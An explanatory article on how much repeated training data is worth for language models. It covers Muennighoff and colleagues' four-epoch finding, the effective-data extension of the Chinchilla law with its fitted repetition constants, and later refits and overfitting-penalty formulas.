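# Data-constrained scaling laws: how much repeated training data is worth

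## The 2023 experiments on repeating training data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that a language model trained on the same text up to about four times is almost as good as one trained on the same total amount of new text. Further passes help less and less, and by around forty they add nothing. The work first appeared at a conference in 2023, and a longer journal version followed in 2025.

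### Tokens, loss and the Chinchilla law

Language models predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text equal to roughly 0.8 of an English word. Training goes through a large body of text in batches, and each batch adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. One full pass through the text is an epoch, so after four epochs the model has trained on every token four times. Researchers score the model by its loss on text kept out of training, and a lower loss is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the test text.

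Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The total is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that processes 178 billion tokens needs about 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. D includes repeated tokens, so a second pass over old text takes as much compute as a first pass over the same amount of new text.

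Anyone with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and his co-authors built to test it:

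L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. With compute fixed, reducing one of these two terms increases the other, and the total loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The constants depend on the text. For C4, a cleaned crawl of English web pages, Muennighoff and colleagues obtained L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353. Because the two exponents are equal, the two penalties are also equal at the best split, which gives D/N = (1488/521)^(1/0.353), or about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio does not depend on the amount of compute, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as much text.

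The advice has held up better than the original fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the parametric formula and found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their corrected fit agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods. The sizes of the original models were also in doubt, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, redid the analysis under three interpretations of the parameter counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

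### Why repetition became a question in 2022

Before the Chinchilla law, developers followed earlier scaling work, which recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Model sizes grew much faster than training sets. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion.

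Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, one with 520 billion on 11 trillion, and one with 1 trillion on 21.2 trillion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

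Eleven trillion tokens is more than 30 terabytes of text. For most languages the available supply is smaller by several orders of magnitude, and even for English, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* predicted that high-quality text would run out around 2024. The obvious solution was to reuse text, which is routine in most of machine learning, but developers of large language models had largely stopped doing it. Aran Komatsuzaki's *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had recommended enlarging the dataset and going through it only once, arguing that overfitting (learning the training text at the expense of text in general) does not occur in a single pass. The Chinchilla law did not show whether repetition would help, because all the training runs used to derive it covered less than one epoch of data.

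One well-known exception was Galactica, a family of models for scientific text, which its developers trained on 106 billion tokens for 4.25 epochs. The loss kept falling until the start of the fifth epoch, when it rose slightly and they stopped training. But they had no comparison model trained once on 450 billion different tokens, so nobody could tell from Galactica how much lower the loss would have been without repetition.

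### How the runs worked

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total and for up to 1,500 epochs. All the models used the architecture and tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Most of the text came from C4. As a check, they repeated some of the experiments on OSCAR, a web corpus with lighter cleaning and more duplicates.

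The datasets were nested, so a run with less unique text always used a subset of the text in a run with more. A lucky draw of documents therefore could not explain a difference between them. Every run repeated its whole dataset and reshuffled it after each epoch. Repeating only part of the data gives different results. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, followed a schedule matched to the planned length of the run. The team judged models on held-out text, whereas Hoffmann and his co-authors had used training loss. Training loss is misleading when data is repeated. The models with the least unique text had the best training loss because they were overfitting to that text.

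Some of the experiments fixed the compute and reduced the amount of unique text, while the others fixed the amount of unique text and increased the compute.

### Fixed compute, shrinking text

For the fixed-compute runs, the team trained models of three sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter: 55 billion tokens for 2.8 billion parameters, 84 billion for 4.2 billion, and 178 billion for 8.7 billion. They trained each size in several runs, keeping the total number of tokens the same but using less unique text, so the number of epochs ranged from one to 44. In the run with the most repetition, the 8.7-billion-parameter model went through 4 billion tokens 44 times.

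Loss rose with every cut in unique text, but only slightly at first. The largest model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher when it was trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens than when it was trained for one epoch on 178 billion. At 44 epochs, loss began to rise partway through training. The pattern was the same on OSCAR. Loss also jumped slightly when some of the 8.7-billion-parameter models entered a new epoch. A similar jump had led Galactica's developers to stop training, but these jumps were temporary, and Galactica would probably have improved with more training.

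A 0.5% difference in loss is hard to interpret, so the team also tested the models on 19 language tasks, with scores rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. The table gives the average scores. The row without CB was recalculated from the published task scores.

| Epochs | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7B parameters, C4 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |
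| The same without CB | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 24.4 | 18.3 |
| 8.7B parameters, OSCAR | 23.1 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| 4.2B parameters, C4 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 2.8B parameters, C4 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |

The top row is too noisy to read closely. The score is higher at four epochs than at one, which is unlikely to be an effect of repetition, and lower at three than at either. Each figure for the 8.7-billion-parameter model comes from a single run, and much of the noise comes from one task, CB, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and has only 56 examples. Its score went from −15.2 at three epochs to 17.9 at four and −22.8 at seven, and a 40-point swing on one task moves a 19-task average by about two points. Without CB, the averages stay within a point of each other up to five epochs,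 fall slightly at seven and drop clearly at 14. HellaSwag, a much larger test of choosing the right ending for a passage, is steadier, with scores of 37.8 at one epoch, 37.4 at four, 36.1 at 14 and 27.5 at 44.

The figures for the smaller models are means over five runs with different random seeds, and they show much the same pattern. For the 4.2-billion-parameter model, the reported error is 1.7 points at one epoch and 0.5 at four, so the task scores could not have revealed any small harm from repetition. The case for four epochs therefore rests on the loss. The task scores show only that performance doesn't change dramatically up to four epochs but does by 44.

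### Fixed text, growing compute

In the other set of runs, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of 100 million, 400 million, or 1.5 billion unique tokens. For each set, they varied the number of parameters and epochs to find the lowest loss achievable with any amount of compute. The smallest set is about as much text as remains for Basque or Slovenian after filtering OSCAR.

For 100 million tokens, the Chinchilla law prescribes a model of about 7 million parameters, trained for one pass over the data. That model had a loss of 8.10, while the best of the 93 models trained on the same text reached 3.72. With 400 million tokens the loss fell from 6.10 to 3.26, and with 1.5 billion from 4.36 to 2.86. Part of the improvement at 100 million tokens is due to the prescribed model having barely begun to learn. A model that assigned equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible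 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

The lowest losses came at roughly 20 to 60 times more parameters and 20 to 60 times more epochs than the one-epoch optimum. The team put the extra compute at around 7,000 times. It is not obvious how they got that figure, since 60 times the parameters and 60 times the epochs would take 3,600 times the compute. On either figure, the last improvements took an extremely large amount of compute.

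Beyond the optimum, more compute made results worse. A model with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens did best at 59 epochs and got worse after that. The optimum stayed at 59 even when the team first removed duplicate passages from C4, so repeats already in the corpus do not explain it. Too many parameters also hurt. After one epoch on 100 million tokens, models with more than 2 billion parameters had a clearly higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion. The team suspected that stronger regularization (techniques such as dropout, which limit how closely a model fits its training text) would make the loss level off instead of rising, but did not test this.

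The loss of three small models, with 14, 44 and 83 million parameters, rose at around 200 epochs and then fell again with more training. Other researchers had already seen this pattern, which is called double descent. It makes it harder to say exactly when repetition becomes harmful, and the team dropped most such runs when fitting their formula for how repeated tokens lose value.

The four-epoch and 59-epoch figures describe different limits. Four epochs is how far a developer can stretch a dataset before the model becomes noticeably worse than one trained on fresh text with the same compute. The 59-epoch figure applies to a developer who has no more text and wants the lowest possible loss, however much compute that takes. That developer should keep training long after repeated tokens have become poor substitutes for new ones, because the repeated tokens still reduce the loss.

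The best run on 100 million tokens, a 146-million-parameter model trained for 59 epochs, ended at a loss of 3.72. Training the same model once on 5.9 billion fresh tokens would take the same compute, and the Chinchilla formula for C4 predicts that its loss would be about 3.1. Repetition therefore produced a far better model than one epoch on the same text, though its loss was still well above what the formula predicts for 59 times as much fresh text.

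Model size differs between the two settings too. In the fixed-compute runs, the model stayed the same size while its dataset shrank, so the 8.7-billion-parameter model that saw 4 billion tokens 44 times was over 40 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for that much text. Its poor result reflects this mismatch in size as well as the number of passes. The fitted formula addresses how best to divide compute between epochs and parameters.

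### Other ways to stretch the text

To fill a training run when text is scarce, Muennighoff and colleagues tried repeating data, loosening the filters that discard text, and replacing some of the text with code.

Filtering improves the quality of training data but reduces the quantity. With repetition, a developer can filter heavily and train on the remaining text more than once. The team started with 178 billion tokens of C4 and kept the quarter that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. They then trained on the remaining 44 billion tokens for nearly two epochs. A 4.2-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 25.3 on the 19 tasks, compared with 22.2 for one trained on unfiltered text. At 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal (21.0 against 20.9).

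Removing every document that shared a 100-character passage with another cut C4 to 21 billion tokens. After four epochs on the remaining data, the larger model's average score was 20.5, lower than without filtering, although most of the drop came from two tasks with erratic scores, CB and the yes-or-no question set BoolQ. On OSCAR, a noisier dataset, both filters helped at both model sizes. The team recommended filtering only noisy datasets, which seems fair, though the filtered results come from single runs.

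In the code experiment, researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of C4 with Python programs, keeping the total at 84 billion tokens. At 4.2 billion parameters, average scores held up until half the data was code, even though all the tasks were in natural language. The average was 22.1 with no code, 23.8 with 50% code and 19.3 with 90%. Some of the gain came from bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles that require tracking people and objects. Models trained on half code scored 23.2 on bAbI, while those trained on C4 alone scored zero, perhaps because the makers of C4 had removed anything resembling code. Without bAbI, the average still rose from 23.4 with no code to 23.8 with half code.

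When text is very scarce, repeating it works better than adding code. The 4.2-billion-parameter model averaged 20.6 after 14 passes over 6 billion tokens of text, compared with 19.3 when it was trained on slightly more text with Python making up 90% of the data.

From these results, the team estimated that doubling a dataset by adding an equal amount of code, then training on the mixture for four epochs, would provide eight times as many tokens, which they expected to be just as good as eight times as much unique data. This estimate multiplies the results of two separate tests, and the factor of eight has much less support than the factor of four because the evidence for the doubling is weaker. The doubling is based on the 4.2-billion-parameter model, whose score without code had an error of nearly two points. In the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, making half the data code lowered the average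 score excluding bAbI from 22.0 to 20.1 on C4 and from 19.6 to 17.9 on OSCAR.

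## The fitted formula for the value of repeated data

To predict the loss of a run on repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law but changed its inputs. They replaced the number of tokens processed with a smaller number, the effective data D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would help the model as much as the repeated dataset.

### Deriving effective data

Suppose a dataset has U unique tokens. The first pass is worth U fresh tokens. On later passes the model has already learned part of what each token can teach it, so the team assumed that every pass keeps a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the value of the pass before. The second pass is then worth (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R_D repetitions (the number of epochs minus one) the total is

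D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R_D) U

This is a geometric series, which sums to

D′ = U + U · ((1 − δ)/δ) · (1 − (1 − δ)^(R_D))

As the repetitions go on, the last bracket approaches 1, and D′ approaches a ceiling of U + U(1 − δ)/δ. The team gave the ratio (1 − δ)/δ the name R*_D, the repetition constant. If δ is small, then 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ) and δ is close to 1/R*_D, so (1 − δ)^(R_D) is close to e^(−R_D/R*_D). Substituting gives the published formula:

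D′ = U + U · R*_D · (1 − e^(−R_D/R*_D))

For small R_D this is almost U(1 + R_D), the full number of tokens processed. (The main text of the paper has a token losing a fraction 1 − 1/R*_D of its value per repetition. The derivation in the appendix makes clear that this is roughly the fraction it keeps.)

The approximation adds little error to any single prediction. With δ = 0.25 and five epochs, D′ is 3.05 times the unique data under the exact series and 3.21 times under the approximation. Because the loss depends on D′ only through its 0.353 power, the data term differs by just 1.8%.

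### Excess parameters and the fitted constants

A model can also be too large for its text. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training set holds a billion tokens or a single one, which cannot be right. The team therefore gave parameters a formula of the same shape. U_N is the model size that the Chinchilla law prescribes for one pass over the unique text, about 0.051 parameters per token on C4. R_N is the excess over that size, N/U_N − 1, and the effective number of parameters is

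N′ = U_N + U_N · R*_N · (1 − e^(−R_N/R*_N))

A model no larger than U_N has no excess, so N′ is simply N. The complete law for C4 is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353

For a single epoch and a model with no excess parameters, this is the Chinchilla law again.

The team held the five Chinchilla constants fixed and fitted only the two new ones, using 182 runs with 7 million to 9 billion parameters and 1 to 500 epochs. This gave R*_D = 15.39 and R*_N = 5.31. The formula had an R² of 0.78, where 1 means accounting for all the variation in loss between runs. Counting repeated tokens and excess parameters at full value gave an R² of 0.14.

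The table shows what R*_D = 15.39 implies. The last two columns compare repeated tokens with fresh ones, which have a value of 1.

| Epochs | D′/U | Average value of the repeated tokens | Value of the next repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

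Muennighoff and colleagues describe R*_D as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, and later work such as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) repeats the term. The term is loose, because the next repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after R*_D × ln 2, or 10.7, repetitions rather than after R*_D. At R_D = R*_D, a little after the sixteenth epoch, the next token is worth 1/e, or 37%, of a fresh one, and the repeated tokens up to that point have averaged 63%.

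### A worked prediction

The following calculation uses the paper's C4 constants but is not in the paper. If every token is fresh, the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 178 billion tokens has a parameter term of 0.163, a data term of 0.160, and a predicted loss of 2.192.

If the 178 billion tokens are instead four passes over 44.5 billion unique tokens, the effective data is 3.73 × 44.5 billion, or 166 billion tokens, and the data term rises to 0.164. The parameter term also rises, even though the model is unchanged, because the prescribed size for 44.5 billion unique tokens is only 2.27 billion parameters. The model is 3.8 times that size, so its effective size drops to 7.25 billion parameters and the parameter term rises to 0.174. The predicted loss is 2.207, an increase of 0.7%. The team measured an increase of 0.5%.

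Nearly three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the parameter term, so using D′ alone overestimates the value of repetition. Under the whole formula, the same model would reach a loss of 2.207 after one pass over about 139 billion fresh tokens. Subtracting the 44.5 billion unique tokens leaves 94.5 billion as the value of the 133.5 billion repeated tokens. Each repeated token is therefore worth 0.71 of a fresh one, compared with 0.91 using D′ alone.

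### More epochs or more parameters

Doubling the epochs takes as much compute as doubling the parameters, and under the Chinchilla law for C4 the two are equally good uses of it. In the fitted formula, R*_N is smaller than R*_D, so as repetition builds up, excess parameters lose value sooner than repeated tokens. With six epochs and a model six times the prescribed size, the next repeated token is worth 72% of a fresh one, but the next parameter has only 39% of its original value. The team advised increasing both, but epochs faster.

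"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" tested its formula with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The Chinchilla law, which counts repeated tokens as fresh, prescribes 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 epochs for that budget. The new formula prescribes 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs. The smaller model had a lower loss (2.359 against 2.376) and a higher average score on the 19 tasks (25.9 against 23.5). Much of the gap in task scores is due to CB, an erratic test with 56 examples. Without CB, the smaller model averages 26.9 and the larger one 26.1. Each figure comes from one run.

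The smaller model also takes less compute to run once trained, so equal loss would have been enough reason to prefer it. The formula predicts nearly equal losses for the two runs, 2.226 and 2.227. Both predictions are about 0.14 below the measured losses, an error much larger than the difference being tested. The paper's plot of predicted and measured loss for the fixed-compute runs does not show this kind of error, because the team shifted each predicted curve to start at the measured one-epoch loss.

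Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced the problem to the five constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had held fixed. Those constants came from 54 C4 data points from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and training code. Muennighoff and colleagues had checked that the constants gave a sensible model size for Gopher's compute. They got 70 billion parameters, close to the 73 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. But this tested only the ratio of parameters to tokens, which can be right even when the predicted loss is wrong. On the 29 of the 182 runs that trained for one epoch, and so repeated no data, the borrowed constants had an R² of only 0.71. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs and got an R² of 0.99.

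With the refitted constants, the ordinary Chinchilla law, which makes no allowance for repetition, had an R² of 0.86 on all 182 runs, compared with 0.77 for the published formula. Adding the two decay terms to the refitted law raised its R² to 0.93, so the law still needs some correction for repetition. But R*_N went from 5.31 to 3,294, which means that excess parameters lose almost no value, and the refitted formula reverses the earlier advice by favoring larger models and fewer epochs.

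The 6.3-billion-parameter model did outperform the 8.7-billion-parameter one, but this is weak evidence for the team's explanation that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated data. Lovelace and colleagues also published Chinchilla constants for a slightly different selection of the 2023 runs. With those constants, the best model for 9.3 × 10²¹ operations has about 5.5 billion parameters, even if every repeated token counts as fresh. The smaller model should then perform better whether or not the explanation is right.

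The same applies to their best-known example, Galactica, whose largest model had 120 billion parameters and was trained on 450 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that 40 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens, or 12.75 epochs, would have been a better use of the compute. They did not expect this to be the exact optimum, since they had fitted the formula to web text and Galactica's corpus was mostly scientific. But with fewer than four tokens per parameter, Galactica was far too large by the ordinary standard as well. If repeated tokens are counted as fresh, the Chinchilla law for C4 gives an optimum of about 52 billion parameters and 1.03 trillion tokens. The full formula predicts that this model would achieve over nine tenths of the improvement expected from the 40-billion-parameter one.

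*DIVER-1* (2025) applied the formula outside language, to models of electrical recordings from inside the brain, and its results give some support to the original ordering. One model family had an R*_D of 9.5 and an R*_N of 3.4, and the other had 19.7 and 0.7, so excess parameters lost value sooner than repeated data in both.

### How far the repetition constant depends on the fit

Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted other versions of the formula to the same 182 runs. One let data lose value but kept every parameter at full value. Another used the exact geometric series for both data and parameters instead of the exponential approximation. The table converts the results to a common scale. Its last column gives each version's prediction for the worked example above, where the measured increase was 0.5%.

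| Version | R*_D | R² | D′/U at 4 epochs | D′/U at 16 | D′/U at 40 | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 15.4 | 0.78 | 3.73 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 0.7% |
| Only data decays | 2.9 | 0.74 | 2.87 | 3.90 | 3.92 | 0.9% |
| Exact series | 95 | 0.81 | 3.94 | 14.8 | 32.9 | 1.6% |

So the ceiling on effective data is about 4, 16 or 96 times the unique text, depending on a choice that barely changes the quality of the fit. The exact series fits slightly better than the published approximation, which the team preferred because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a formula, but they aren't evidence that 15.4 is more accurate than 95.

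The versions differ mainly in which term accounts for the value lost to repetition. In the exact-series fit, repeated tokens keep 99% of their value from one pass to the next, and the parameter term accounts for nearly all the loss. In the data-only fit, D′ must account for all of it. The fixed-compute runs cannot separate these explanations, because cutting the unique text at a constant model size raises R_D and R_N together. The runs on a fixed set of text vary the two separately, but evidently not in a way that determines both constants.

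Other groups have had the same difficulty. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), some fits put R*_N at 0.1, the lowest value the fitting program allowed, because the experiments varied the epochs without varying the model size to match. In the main experiments of Lovelace and colleagues, the fitted value was about 500,000. In both cases the data did not determine the constant, so neither value is a meaningful estimate of it.

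R*_D can be estimated more precisely within a single set of runs, but it varies between sets. Lovelace and colleagues obtained 7.8 on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and 7.4 on a more heavily filtered version of it. Raising the weight decay (regularization that pulls parameters toward zero during training) to ten times its standard strength increased the FineWeb figure to 14.3. They got 38.7 for the 2023 runs, using refitted Chinchilla constants and a looser rule for which runs to include.

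Some of this variation may be systematic. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) let the constant depend on model size and on the number of unique tokens per parameter, and it fell as either grew. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted equation gives roughly 19 for a 14-million-parameter model and roughly 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Holding the constant fixed, as the 2023 formula does, made the error on held-out runs about 40% larger. Their constants are not directly comparable with 15.4, because their formula has no separate decay for excess parameters and the data term has to include the effect of an oversized model. Still, their results suggest that a single value, averaged over models from 7 million to 9 billion parameters, could be a poor guide for the smallest and largest models.

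The figure of 15.4 is therefore best used with R*_N = 5.31, the other half of the fitted pair, and the C4 constants. This matters for anyone who uses 15.4 on its own, as Epoch AI did in its forecasts of the text supply. The choice of version changes D′ moderately at four epochs and by a factor of eight at 40.

### Runs in which the loss rises

D′ and N′ can level off but never fall, so the formula never predicts that more training or more parameters will make a model worse. In the experiments, both sometimes did. The team removed most of those runs before fitting, but could not identify them all because for some amounts of data they had trained only one model and could not tell whether its loss had already begun to rise. The R² of 0.78 therefore applies to a selected set of runs, and the formula predicts a loss well below the measured one for the models trained for 44 epochs.

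They replied that the omission is harmless in practice, because a developer can stop training when the loss starts to rise, or use a smaller model if the current one is too large. The formula therefore doesn't need to predict how bad the loss would become if training continued. This works fairly well for small models. The 146-million-parameter model did best on 100 million tokens at 59 epochs, and by that point D′ has reached 98% of its ceiling, so the formula predicts almost no gain from further repetition.

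The reply is weaker for someone planning a large run, because stopping early leaves the learning-rate schedule unfinished. The planner needs to know beforehand how many epochs a given model can take, and larger models begin to overfit sooner. Lovelace and colleagues found that, even within a range of 16 epochs, the formula's predictions were too low at high epoch counts, and the error was greater for models that were large relative to their text.

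Muennighoff and colleagues did try a version that allows harm. Instead of shrinking D and N, it shrinks their exponents:

L = E + A/N^(α · max(0, 1 − R_N/R*_N)) + B/D^(β · max(0, 1 − R_D/R*_D))

As an exponent falls toward zero, its denominator falls toward 1 and the loss rises. They fitted this form to 296 runs, including those they had previously excluded, and got R*_N of about 2,041 and R*_D of about 26,531. The fit correctly predicted that excess parameters hurt before excess epochs do. But it predicted that the returns from repetition fade much too slowly, and that extra epochs begin to hurt only beyond the range of the experiments. The team also had no mathematical justification for the form, and dropped it.

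Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested how much the omission worsens predictions. They refitted several formulas to the 2023 runs that used less compute, then used them to predict the results of the tenth that used the most. The typical error was about 9% for the Chinchilla law, 8% for the 2023 formula and 6% for their own, which includes a term for overfitting.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that better training settings would prevent the harm from excess parameters. To test this, they tried an established method of choosing settings such as the learning rate for larger models, but on 100 million tokens it gave a higher loss than their defaults. However, that method does not set the strength of regularization. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned it in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* and found that the best weight decay was 30 times the standard value. With that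 change, the loss kept falling as they added parameters to a model trained on a fixed amount of text. This supports the suspicion of Muennighoff and colleagues, and is a better result than the plateau they expected.

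## Later experiments that tested the four-epoch rule

The value of the repetition constant depends heavily on the formula researchers fit. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly by comparing each run on repeated text with actual runs on fresh text. They found that a second epoch is nearly as good as new data. For models trained on up to about 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs.

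### Reading the value off measured losses

The main experiment covered models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on web text at 5 to 300 tokens per parameter for 1 to 16 epochs. The team also trained every model size once on increasing amounts of fresh text. For each repeated run, they could then look up how much fresh text would have brought the same model to the same loss. Calling that amount U_eq, they defined the value of a repeated token as

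η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

D − U is the number of repeated tokens. η is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh text and 0 if they add nothing. It is an average over all the repeated tokens, so a token in the last epoch is worth less than η on average.

In one example, a model with 59 million parameters trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens. Its loss was 1.0308 bits per byte (measured per byte of text instead of per token), against 1.0296 after one epoch on 50 billion fresh tokens. Reaching 1.0308 with only fresh tokens would have taken about 46.2 billion, so the second pass was worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens and η was 0.85. But the team treats a change in loss of 0.002 as noise, and a change that small would put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. Values of η from a single run are therefore rough, especially after long training, when the loss curve is nearly flat.

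Across the main experiment, η for a second epoch was between 0.87 and 1.02. How fast it fell after that depended on the training budget. At 5 tokens per parameter, η was zero or negative by eight epochs, while at 300 it was still about 0.65. The number of epochs at which η reaches one half was approximately

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

Here R counts all epochs, including the first. The measured values were four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter, and they barely depended on model size.

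These values are lower than the 2023 formula implies. At 20 tokens per parameter, the full formula gives a half-value point between seven and eight epochs, and D′ alone gives one of about 25. Some of the difference may come from the training settings, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout.

### Why reports about model size disagreed

Chai and Xiong also measured how much higher the loss was than after one epoch on the same total amount of fresh text. This excess loss followed a single variable:

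z = (R − 1)N/U

The excess loss was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The parameter count includes the vocabulary embeddings. Four epochs at 20 total tokens per parameter leave five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and the excess is about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the loss.

This is consistent with the 2023 finding that a model trained for four epochs is almost as good as one trained on four times as much unique text, even though the repeated tokens have lost a substantial part of their value by then. Loss falls so slowly with more data that training on much less of it makes a model only slightly worse.

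The variable z also explains why some experiments found that larger models tolerate less repetition and others did not. It grows with model size when the amount of unique text is fixed, but barely changes when the text grows in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong tested both cases, and a third in which half of the training tokens came from a subset used eight times.

| Held fixed | Model sizes | What happened as models grew |
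|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 127M to 2B | The best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23M to 1.2B | The best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| 20 training tokens per parameter, half from the repeated subset | 45M to 1.2B | The excess loss fell by a third |

Other work with a fixed supply of text is consistent with the first row. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialized text with generic web text. On a scientific and mathematical corpus, 16 passes over the specialized text beat eight for a 50-million-parameter model. At 520 million parameters, eight passes beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons, despite using half as many training tokens. A developer who moves to a larger model therefore needs to cut the number of epochs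 only if the supply of text stays the same.

Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value faster when there are more unique tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Qin and colleagues inferred the values from a fitted formula and tuned the weight decay. When Chai and Xiong also inferred values from a formula, their trend disappeared, so the difference in method may partly explain the disagreement.

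The best number of epochs also differs greatly from that in the 2023 experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues' 146-million-parameter model kept improving for 59 epochs on 100 million tokens. For that ratio of text to parameters, Chai and Xiong's fit puts the best number below four, although their fixed-text runs used ten times as much text. They also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), but heavy repetition was still very harmful when they switched to the usual one. The learning rate and regularization could also explain the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects.

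### Formulas that allow for harm

Lovelace and colleagues changed the Chinchilla law so that its predicted loss can rise with repetition. They count every repeated token at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · R_D · N/U

The last term is the constant P multiplied by z, since R_D equals R − 1. The team trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and got P = 0.023. The loss penalty for each extra epoch is therefore 0.023 for a model with one unique token per parameter and about 0.001 for a model with 20. In a more flexible version with four constants, the penalty grows with R_D to the power 1.7, so each further epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

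On the runs with more than one epoch, the version with one constant had an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.58 for the 2023 formula refitted to the same data. Chai and Xiong found something similar on their own runs, where a formula with an additive penalty had a typical error of 3.2%, compared with 13.1% for one based on effective data.

Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with one epoch on the same text. Of these, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single epoch, which no formula based on effective data can predict. Nearly all of the 21 used either 16 epochs and at most 20 training tokens per parameter, or eight epochs and five tokens per parameter. The large error therefore comes mostly from extreme repetition and is weak evidence about how well effective data works for a few epochs.

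The form of the penalty carries over between experiments better than its size does. Lovelace and colleagues fitted P to the 2023 runs and got 0.0029, about an eighth of the value for their own models. This smaller value is consistent with the much later turning points in the 2023 experiments.

The penalty changes the recommended way to spend extra compute. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

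| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 700M | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula, refitted | 950M | 7 | 19.3 |
| Additive penalty | 2.2B | 3 | 17.7 |

With half as much compute, the models chosen using the first two formulas had reached perplexities of 19.0 and 18.7, so doubling the compute made the results worse. Under both formulas, the extra compute went to a larger model and more epochs, which together more than doubled R_D · N/U. According to the additive formula, developers should enlarge the model and reduce the number of epochs once the budget passes a certain point.

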